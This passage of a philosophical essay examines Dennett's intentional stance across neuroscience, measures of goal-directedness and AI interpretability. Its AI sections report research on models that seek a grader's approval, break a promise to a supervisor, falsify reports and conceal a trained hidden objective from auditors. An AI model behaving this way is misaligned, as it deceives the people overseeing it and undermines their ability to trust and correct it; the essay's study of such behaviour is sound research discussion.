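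Limited data can easily produce incompatible mappings. Suppose a region is active when people study new words and quiet when they recall old ones. One researcher calls it an encoder and another calls it a novelty detector, and both labels fit. Asking people to study a familiar list again would distinguish the two, since an encoder should stay active and a novelty detector should go quiet. More experiments would resolve this disagreement, but it would be more troubling if two mappings still fit equally well after every experiment. Gessell and De Brigard suggest that neuroscientists might then have to settle for the best mapping, or the best set of mappings, they can get. Dennett had already accepted something similar about rival interpretations of a person's beliefs.

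De Brigard restated the objection more strongly in 2024. He wrote that by extending the intentional stance to neurons, Dennett was "jeopardizing the very possibility of the hierarchical decomposition" that his functionalism required. The original paper had said only that mapping mental states to neural structures might be difficult or even impossible. The stronger version doesn't follow, because a whole can have a hierarchy of functions even if the parts that perform them have other goals.

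### What would keep selfish neurons on the job?

A bakery is a hierarchy of this kind. From above, we can divide its work into buying flour, baking and selling. From below, we may find that the woman at the oven wants to pay her rent and get home early, and neither goal involves bread. Yet anyone who watched her for a morning could tell that she is the baker. Both descriptions fit her because the bakery pays her to bake, so she makes bread to earn her rent.

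The link between a worker's incentives and the firm's product can also fail. If the bakery pays by the loaf, the baker may make smaller loaves, and a customer who wants to know why has to ask what the baker wants. Workers with their own aims therefore create a mismatch only where their incentives reward something other than what the firm is meant to produce. To apply this to neurons, we need to know what could serve as their incentive, as wages do for workers.

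In 2018 the journal teorema published Gessell and De Brigard's paper in a symposium on Dennett's book, along with Dennett's comments on each contribution. His comments on the philosophers David Spurrett and Hayley Clatterbuck bear directly on the question of wages.

Spurrett had proposed that an animal's possible actions compete, and that its preferences help decide which wins. Scientists who study such choices often speak of a "common currency" in which the brain compares, say, food with safety. In *Comment on Spurrett*, Dennett (2018) asked what neurons would buy with dopamine if we took this metaphor almost literally. He suggested that they might grow more dendrites, the branches that receive signals, which would gain them more connections, then more influence, and finally security. This supplies a link missing from his 2008 essay. A programmer can invent a counter that tracks how useful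 each part of a program is, but a brain has no such designer, so Dennett proposed that "perhaps a physiologically grounded economy plays the underlying control role."

Dennett offered this as a question, without evidence. A baker keeps baking because his wages depend on making bread, but a neuron's influence over other neurons doesn't depend on its usefulness in the same way. In an epileptic seizure, a group of neurons can make huge numbers of others fire with it, which makes the group very influential but does the person no good. For Dennett's economy to keep neurons doing useful work, their influence would have to depend on how things turn out for the animal.

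Computer scientists have built economies that meet this condition. A writer on LessWrong, in *questioning computationalism*, was baffled by Dennett's view that competition among neurons might be essential to intelligence, since programmers have simulated competition in software for decades. One example is the "bucket brigade" that John Holland developed for programs made of many competing rules. Each rule has a balance and bids a fixed share of it for the right to act. A winning rule pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it, and the last rule to act collects any reward the program receives.

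Suppose one rule makes a simulated animal turn when it meets a wall, and a second makes it eat the food behind the wall. The food is worth 10, and each rule bids a tenth of its balance. If the eating rule has a balance of 50, it pays 5 to the turning rule and collects 10, so its balance rises to 55. It keeps rising towards 100, where the bid equals the reward. By then the turning rule is also receiving 10 each time, although the reward for the food goes directly to the eating rule. A rule that turned the animal the wrong way would pay its bids, earn nothing, and soon have too little to win the bidding again.

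We can describe the turning rule from below as trying to increase its balance, or from above as the part that gets the animal around walls. Both descriptions are accurate, and a researcher could match one to the other, so competition among the parts does not by itself produce a mismatch. The descriptions match when the parts' earnings depend on the success of the whole, as Holland designed them to in this program.

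Of the brain mechanisms covered so far, the closest to Dennett's economy is the reward signal that steers Seung's synapses towards what benefits the animal. But this signal makes Dennett's economy less necessary, because a synapse that follows its rule can benefit the animal without the neuron earning or wanting a reward.

People in a firm can also act on their understanding of its purpose, which neurons can't do. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, warned against pressing the comparison between organisms and human institutions too far, because cells are "incredibly myopic and incurious" next to the people who staff an institution. A baker who smells burning can rescue the bread even if nobody pays her to, because she knows what a bakery is for. A neuron has only the signals that reach it, so it can't make up for poor signals by understanding the larger aim. It also can't plot against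 the organism, as an employee can against a firm.

### A function without a part

In the same comment, Dennett raised a doubt about analysis from above. When we try to work out how a mind was built, we tend to think like a designer who knew the task in advance, whereas in evolution the means and the ends emerge together. He called the kinds of mind in his own theory "specs", which give only hints of how a brain might implement them.

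A system may achieve everything its specification requires without having a separate part for each requirement. Dennett gave an example in his comment on Spurrett. An animal needs a "functional bottleneck" where its options compete, but he thought this was unlikely to be an anatomical one, a single place in the brain that everything passes through.

Encoding and retrieval may be like this too. In 2002, Michael Hasselmo and colleagues proposed a model of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Its activity rises and falls several times a second in a pattern called the theta rhythm. In the model, input from the cortex dominates during one phase of the rhythm, and the connections that store memories change easily. In the opposite phase, those connections drive the cells and hardly strengthen. If the model is right, the hippocampus encodes and retrieves memories using the same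 cells at different times, rather than a separate part for each function.

The psychologist's distinction is sound here, but it corresponds to two states of one circuit, so a researcher looking for two separate places would find no clean mapping. This is much less damaging than the case of Gessell and De Brigard's network, whose function has no counterpart in the psychology.

### A compass made of neurons

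Groups of neurons can also have functions that we would never find by treating each neuron as an agent with its own goals. A good example is how an animal keeps track of the direction it is facing. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that a set of neurons could do this if they were connected in a ring. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and suppresses those further round, either directly or through other cells. Only one patch of activity can then persist, and its position on the ring represents the animal's heading. When the animal turns, other neurons shift the patch by a corresponding amount. Information from landmarks corrects errors that build up.

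In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a patch in the fruit fly. They held a fly's head still while it walked on a ball inside a small virtual arena, and recorded activity in a ring-shaped part of its brain. One patch of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, even in darkness. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to switch on neurons elsewhere in the ring. A new patch formed there and the old one disappeared, as the theory predicts.

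Here the functions found from above match those found from below very well. According to the analysis, a compass must store a direction, add each turn to it and correct it by landmarks, and researchers have found circuits in the fly that do these things. This description takes the design stance towards groups of cells, and it stays true whether each neuron simply does its assigned job or competes for energy. A description at this middle level could therefore bridge the gap that worries Gessell and De Brigard.

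The fly is a favourable case, though, because its brain is small, its compass circuit happens to be laid out like a compass, and keeping track of direction is a much better-defined job than remembering or reasoning. The evidence from human brains is more mixed.

### Do psychological categories pick out brain regions?

In *Neural Reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments. He sorted them into eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, emotion, memory and mathematics, and found that a typical brain region was active in nine of them. He proposes that circuits which originally served one purpose often acquire new uses without losing the old one. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether a region is "for" memory, since memory may be only one of many tasks that use it. Tufts University's *Publications* lists a commentary on Anderson's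 paper that Dennett wrote with Justin Junge in 2010.

The psychologist Russell Poldrack had put a number on the problem in 2006, in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*. He chose Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that neurologists have associated with speech since the nineteenth century, and asked how strongly activity there suggests that a person is using language. In a large database, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons from language experiments, or 19.1%. It was also active in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons, or 8.5%. If we think beforehand that language is as likely as not to be involved, then after seeing the activity we should put the chance at

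0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

One of the most famous matches between a psychological function and a brain region raises the probability only from 50% to 69%.

Part of this weakness comes from the method. Brains differ in shape, so averaging across many people blurs neighbouring regions. Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher (2012) located the relevant areas separately in each person and found that Broca's area contains parts that respond specifically to language, right beside others that respond to many kinds of difficult task. What had looked like one region with several functions was at least two regions, one of which matches the psychological category quite well.

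Researchers can also change the categories. Elizabeth Beam and colleagues (2021) had a computer analyse nearly 20,000 brain-imaging articles and group psychological terms by the brain areas reported alongside them. The resulting links between functions and brain structures held up better in articles it had not yet analysed than links based on experts' leading frameworks. This suggests that some mismatches come from a poor list of functions and that a better list would reduce them. But the computer could only regroup terms that psychologists already used, so this method will not find P if psychology has no word for it.

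### A chip whose hierarchy was already known

The problem with all of these studies is that nobody knows the right answer in advance. When researchers fail to find an encoder, the brain may not have one, or their methods may be unable to detect it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried to separate these possibilities in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know its hierarchy completely. Registers hold numbers, a unit does arithmetic, and circuits decode instructions. All of these consist of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

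Jonas and Kording simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study what patients can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. The remaining 385 were each needed for only one or two of the games.

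The chip has no part for *Donkey Kong*, since the game is a program that the chip runs. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* happened to depend on in the test does a small share of some general job, such as addition. A researcher might mistakenly conclude from the test that it is a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

Other methods also gave results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched most often when the last dot drawn on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some cells in the visual system respond most to a particular stimulus. But no transistor has the function of handling brightness. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few overall patterns, some of the patterns corresponded to real signals, such as the chip's clock and its reading and writing of memory. But none of the methods revealed the hierarchy of registers, arithmetic and instructions.

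If these methods can miss a hierarchy that exists, then a neuroscientist's failure to find a match is weak evidence against one. How weak depends on how often the methods succeed when a match exists. If they miss it nine times out of ten, someone who started out thinking a match was as likely as not would lower the probability only from 50% to about 47% after a failed search. We can't infer the true rate for brains from the chip, because the two differ in many ways. For instance, neurons are not interchangeable switches, and a brain can often compensate for the loss of a few cells, which a chip usually can't do.

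The *Donkey Kong* transistor should also make us suspicious of apparent matches. It matched a function on the researchers' list, but the match was spurious because the list contained games instead of operations like addition. The label "encoder" could be the same kind of mistake. One way to find out is to test predictions about tasks that nobody has tried yet. An engineer who correctly identifies an adder can predict what will go wrong in a fourth game if the adder breaks, whereas the label "*Donkey Kong* transistor" gives no reason to expect anything to go wrong in that game.

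## Does describing an AI system by its beliefs and goals explain what it does?

In 1971 Dennett readily treated a chess computer as a rational opponent, but he was warier of the AI systems he saw at the end of his life. His 2017 book describes evolution and computing as two ways of getting "competence without comprehension". In one of its examples, lift operators follow a rulebook for serving the floors. Engineers later built similar rules into an automatic controller, which does the operator's job without understanding any of it. Dennett thought the machine-learning systems of the time were also competent without comprehension. He worried less about machines outwitting us than about people giving authority to machines that don't understand what they are doing.

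By 2023 chatbots could hold a conversation, and Dennett's warning became sharper. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for The Atlantic, he compared software that passes for a person to forged money. He feared that whoever controls such software could use our fears and anxieties to control us. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and asking for laws against making them. The intentional stance makes us vulnerable because we adopt it towards anything that seems to talk sense, and Dennett thought even experts could hardly stop themselves.

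A blog post, *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, calls it odd for Dennett to describe chatbots as counterfeit people. He had long argued that a "zombie" that is like a conscious person in every observable way would be conscious, which seems to imply that a perfect imitation of a person could not be counterfeit. Dennett could answer that the chatbots of 2023 were not perfect imitations. A chatbot could fool someone for ten minutes but not for a month, just as a forged banknote can fool a shopkeeper but not a bank. But this answer gets weaker as the software improves, and it makes the difference between real and counterfeit depend on tests that somebody has to run.

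A chatbot can be described as having beliefs and goals, but it is harder to show that this description is needed to explain what the chatbot does, and impressive anecdotes are not enough. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they see the same dangers in work on scheming. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who taught Nim, the best-known chimp in those studies, at first thought that Nim was making sentences. When he reviewed the videotapes, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

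### Whose beliefs would they be?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan urged similar caution in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Suppose we ask a language model who first walked on the Moon, and it answers "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, we have really asked which words are most likely to follow ours, given the text the model learned from. He thought words like "knows", which engineers use harmlessly about much simpler programs, become misleading when a program talks as fluently as we do, though he didn't want to ban them.

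With Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, Shanahan later suggested in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we apply the words to a character the model is playing. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model can answer every question consistently without having settled on an object, and if we make it give its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. We would then be wrong to say that it believed all along that the object was a mouse. (A model that can write private notes before it answers could commit itself to one object, so this depends on how people have set the model up.)

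At least three things might have the beliefs we attribute to an AI system: the model, one conversation with it, and a character within the conversation. Suppose a user says that her name is Ana and asks the model to play a doctor in 1800. The model has information about germs and will use it in other conversations. The information that the user is called Ana exists only in this conversation. The doctor believes that bad air causes fever, and that belief helps predict the doctor's advice. I see no need to choose only one of the three as the holder of beliefs, since each attribution predicts something different. But "the AI believes that bad air causes fever" is too vague to test until we say which of them we mean.

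In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein asked whether a language model has inner states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They found good evidence for the representations but thought the evidence about action was inconclusive. At the time ChatGPT mostly answered questions, whereas a model that works on a task for hours gives an observer far more actions to predict.

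In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers explain AI systems by their *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler, and that they find these attitudes by studying mechanisms as well as behaviour. The central challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to build a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. Success would show that the beliefs we ascribe to an AI when we interpret its behaviour match something in its mechanisms. If thought logging failed, those beliefs might still predict behaviour well, as Dennett insisted in the human case.

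### Turning the stance into a number

Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. An observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, and then applies Bayes' rule to what the system does:

Probability of an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

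*G* is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and *D* is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over possible rules. Orseau and colleagues compared *G* and *D* for a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle had one of four goals, one for each balloon. As a device, it chose each move according to what was in front of it and which way it had just moved. With 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, there are about 280 trillion possible rules. The comparison classified some paths as the work of a device and others as the work of an agent.

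A simpler, made-up example shows how such a calculation works. A creature on a grid can move in four directions, and there is food far to its right. It makes ten moves, all towards the food. A creature moving at random would do this with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. A creature that heads for the food nine times out of ten would do it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The ten moves are therefore about 366,000 times more likely if the creature is seeking food.

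But that only rules out the random mover. A creature with a fixed habit of going right nine times out of ten would also make these ten moves with probability 0.35, and watching a thousand more wouldn't distinguish it from the food-seeker. To do that, we have to move the food. If we put it on the left, the food-seeker goes left with probability 0.9, while the creature with the habit goes left only about one time in thirty, because its other moves are spread over three directions. One move to the left then favours the goal by 27 to 1, and two favour it by 729 to 1.

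An AI system's behavior can suggest a goal it doesn't have. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a program that learned to play a video game in which it earned a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The program seemed to be seeking the coin, but it had learned to run to the right.

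Moving the food won't distinguish a system that seeks food from a device that has a separate rule for every place the food could be. One version of the method by Orseau and colleagues therefore halves a description's starting probability for each extra bit of length. This agrees with common sense in Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a curve, so physics gives the better description. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device or by its goal. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo would take an enormous list of numbers to describe as a device, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

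Orseau and colleagues point out that a program that plans the best route to a goal is itself a device, so anyone can redescribe an agent as a device by including the planner in the description. If the planner takes 20 bits, no amount of evidence can favour the agent description by more than about a million to one. We can also penalise descriptions that take a long time to compute, which counts against a device that includes the planner. But then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for its planning, and Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the agent's starting probability to compensate. So the result depends partly on how much the observer can compute, which is the point Nozick raised with his Martians.

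MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal only with chance. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best:

Score = average of [log(probability the goal-based model gives to the actual choice) − log(probability of that choice at random)]

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also assigns this an 80% probability. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, while a coin toss gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because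 its behaviour is just as far from chance.

We can use the same formula on a mouse that always goes right. It scores 0 for wanting cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, it would score 0.69. The formula can therefore distinguish a goal from a habit only if the experimenter varies the position of the cheese. The result also depends on which goals we consider, since the same mouse gets the maximum score for "wants to be on the right".

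*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong to me. An observer chooses the goals and situations to test, but after that the score depends on what the mouse does, and two observers who make the same choices will get the same number. The criticism does rule out a single score for how goal-directed something is in general.

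Newer tests are designed to separate a model's goals from its abilities. A system can miss its goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able, and MacDermott and colleagues' score doesn't distinguish these. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how well models did each part of a task separately, then how fully they used those abilities on the whole task. Most models didn't fully use the abilities they had shown, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

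### Changing a belief to test for a desire

In these tests the experimenter changes the world and watches what the system does. With a language model, the experimenter can also change what the model believes. Højmark and colleagues did this to investigate *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. A model that cares only about the grader's verdict will behave just like one that cares about doing what the developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

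One way to test whether a model aims to please its grader is to convince it that the grader likes a certain style of code, and see whether it changes style. Researchers tried something similar, but the results were uninformative. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it learned from invented documents that European Union law preferred a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model might likewise follow the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it.

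*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model is trying to please its grader or its users. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the users prefer single ones, while in the other's these preferences are reversed. If both copies do what their own grader prefers, they can't be trying to please the users. The documents describe only preferences and never show an AI acting on them, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

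Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It correctly identified the grader-pleaser and the leadership-pleaser, but rated the user-pleaser as leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model's training, since the original model had leaned towards the grader and the user-pleaser had learned its role least well.

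They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When two of the other authorities disagreed, the later versions behaved much like the earlier ones. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

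The most striking test involves a lie. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can complete its coding task only by using it. One copy believes that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other believes the reverse. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
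|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column divides the odds of breaking the promise under one belief by the odds under the other. For the late version, this ratio is (87/13) ÷ (9/91), or about 68. In the coding-style tests, the researchers use the logarithm of this ratio. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same difference between the early and late versions.

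This is the best evidence so far that an intentional description of a language model can be needed. The prediction requires both a belief and a desire. It covers quotation marks, broken promises and false reports, which share only the model's belief about what the grader will say. An engineer with the weights could calculate each answer, but nobody has a workable lower-level account from which we could have predicted all of these results in advance.

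The numbers make the evidence for the desire look more specific than it is. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, and acknowledge that this covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, and these motives could lead to different behaviour in situations nobody has tested. The evidence also has more ordinary limitations. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they contain so much about honesty. Models also sometimes recognise a conflict between grader and user as a test, and choose the user because they expect the evaluator to approve.

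### One goal or fifty-two habits?

Højmark and colleagues knew which desire they were looking for. In the earlier *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a goal they knew nothing about. They define an objective much as Dennett might, saying that a model has one if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing it across a wide range of settings, including ones outside its training. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally.

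The researchers first had to give a model a goal. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, however unsuitable, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. It began to exploit the other five as well, which it should have ignored if it had learned only 47 separate habits. It even exploited new biases described in a news article it had just read. Versions that had not been trained on the documents did this much less. In effect, when the researchers changed which answers the model believed would score well, its behavior changed to match.

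They also trained the model to conceal what it was doing, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it:

| Team | Did it look inside the model? | Did it have the training data? | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Found the goal | 1.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Found the goal | 31 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Found the goal | 10 |
| 4 | No | No | Failed | More than 70 |

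Team 1's success seems to show the value of examining a model's internals. The team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of them was about biases in reward models, and it led the researcher directly to the invented documents.

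But Team 3 succeeded without looking inside the model. It wrote the first words of the model's private notes and let the model continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team something to search for in the training data. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search program could have replaced Team 1's method. Given the same sentence, the program ranked one of the invented documents 20th in the whole collection, without access to the model. The autoencoder did better on some inputs where the search program usually found nothing, such as a conversation in which the model puts chocolate in a recipe. We can't conclude much from the hours in the table, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and experience. The clearest difference is between the teams that had the training data and the one that didn't.

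Team 4 had what the intentional stance is supposed to need, a system it could question freely, though only for about two days. It noticed many strange behaviours, but identified fewer than 15% of those it was looking for. It couldn't tell whether the model had a single goal or somebody had trained it to do each strange thing separately, because both explanations fitted what the team had seen. The training data would have helped, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviours. The intentional description was correct and would have predicted the model's behaviour well, but the team couldn't find it from behaviour alone in the time it had.

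A larger study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), also found limited benefit from looking inside models. It built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator examine each one. The investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that examine the model's inside helped with some kinds of model, but sparse autoencoders added little. The investigator sometimes failed to use helpful evidence that a tool had revealed, so the results depend partly on the investigator.

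Marks and colleagues' model also provides some evidence about whether beliefs belong to a model or to a character it writes. They had trained it to keep its secret when speaking as the assistant. When they let it write the user's side of the conversation too, the "user" revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of conversations, against 0.2% for the assistant. When it continued a plain text about the assistant, it revealed crucial information 11.4% of the time. The model as a whole seems to have the information, and to conceal it mostly when speaking as the assistant. These numbers are only suggestive, because the model had been trained on so much text about the biases that it mentioned them in 2.4% of the texts it wrote without a prompt.

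### "It only predicts the next word"

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that the model only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to much older disagreements about what language and cognition are. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, quote several versions of the next-word claim, such as "autocomplete on steroids", and call the mistake behind it the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen but is also worth a hundred dollars.

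A more careful sceptic adds the premise that next-word prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this. They also argue that if "everything it does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the system understands them, and if it excludes understanding them, the sceptic has assumed what is in dispute.

The second half of the dilemma doesn't quite work. A sceptic can describe the system's behaviour neutrally, as producing certain strings of words, and claim to explain all of those strings without begging the question. But the same argument would also rule out human beliefs, since Nozick's Martians could explain everything we do by physics.

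The phrase is also less informative than it sounds, because it names a task but not a method. A system could predict what follows "347 × 28 =" by recalling a memorised answer or by multiplying. The phrase doesn't describe all of the training either. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards answers that score well, and these needn't be the most likely continuation of any human-written text. The versions of o3 that broke their promises had undergone a great deal of reinforcement learning.

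Cappelen and Dever go well beyond answering the sceptic and argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from what they call a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. They then argue that having some mental states requires having others. Whatever reliably answers questions knows things, whatever knows things believes them, and answering is an action, which requires intentions and goals. They offer this as an argument from evidence, so a critic can't refute it just by imagining a mindless machine that behaves the same way. Even if such a machine is possible, they can still hold that a mind is the natural explanation of ChatGPT's behaviour.

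The weak point is the observation. Cappelen and Dever say that people are right well over 99% of the time about what has a mind, and almost never make mistakes about people or refrigerators. But we made those judgements in a world where nothing except people could talk. If a shopkeeper has never seen a forged banknote, his perfect record with real ones doesn't show how well he would spot a forgery. Dennett worries that language models are counterfeit people. Cappelen and Dever reply, correctly, that the 1960s chatbot ELIZA didn't fool people for long, but ELIZA was a very poor counterfeit. The experiments with moved goals and altered beliefs are better evidence than our impressions, and each supports a single attribution.

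The sceptic's best argument comes from a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and answers by looking up the reply. From outside it seems intelligent. *Philosophers Challenge the Idea That AI Lacks True Understanding* reports a consensus among philosophers that it would not be, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Some philosophers disagree, including Pelczar, who argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that the right relation between inputs and outputs is enough for a mind, whatever structure supports it. But if the majority is right, learning what kind of mechanism a system has can show that a mental description of it is false, although learning merely that it has a mechanism cannot.

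No language model could store every sensible conversation, as Block's machine does. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Some of what a model does could still be retrieval. *Philosophers Challenge the Idea That AI Lacks True Understanding* suggests that many of GPT-4's feats may have been, since its training data probably covered much of the internet. We can check this for any one ability by changing the question until the answer can't be in the training data. The late version of o3 passes such a test, because its documents about what graders like were invented and contained no examples of an AI acting on them.

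Such tests can rule out simple retrieval, but they don't show what the model does instead. Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside would settle whether it thinks. A person can follow the rules of grammar even if no part of the brain applies those rules as they speak, so failing to find a step of reasoning inside a model doesn't prove that the model isn't reasoning. And if researchers find a unit that responds most strongly to pictures that look to us like a dog's snout, they still need an argument that the unit represents snouts. Cappelen and Dever are right that we can find a mechanism without knowing what it means. But we can learn whether a model that answers "9,716" multiplied 347 by 28 or remembered the result only by finding the mechanism that produced the answer.

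## How far has the behaviour of neural networks been traced to arithmetic?

Every step of a language model's computation is arithmetic, whether the model is multiplying 347 by 28, writing a poem or breaking a promise. Engineers built this mechanism before there was any behaviour to explain, whereas Dennett could only predict that science would one day find a mechanism beneath the last homunculus in a brain.

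A large model performs billions of operations for each word, and no single one of them is about rhymes or promises. We lack an intermediate level of explanation that covers what groups of operations do and how they add up to something we could describe as a belief or a goal. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for such explanations in the computations inside a trained network. Since we know that some mechanism does the homunculus's job, discharging the homunculus now means finding out which mechanism does it and how, rather than showing that one could.

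### Addition on a 113-hour clock

The most complete success concerns a network that can only add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 is 7.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a kind of late jump that researchers call *grokking*. The network answered the training pairs correctly both before and after the jump, but by the end it was calculating the answers.

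We can follow its method on a 12-hour clock. The network's first table of weights turns each number into the sine and cosine of an angle. An hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 becomes 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The network then combines the two angles by rules from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

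The angle with this sine and cosine is 60°, which is 2 o'clock. No separate step is needed to check whether the total has passed 12, because sine and cosine repeat after every full turn.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*a* + *b*) cos *c* + sin(*a* + *b*) sin *c* = cos(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. Cos *c* and sin *c* are the same for every question, so the last weights can store them, and the network only has to multiply and add.

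A clock with one hand would make this risky. In the example, 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock both score 0.87, and on a 113-hour clock the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several hands that turn at different speeds. On the 12-hour clock, we could add a second hand that moves 150° per hour:

| Answer | Score from the first hand | Score from the second hand | Total |
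|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

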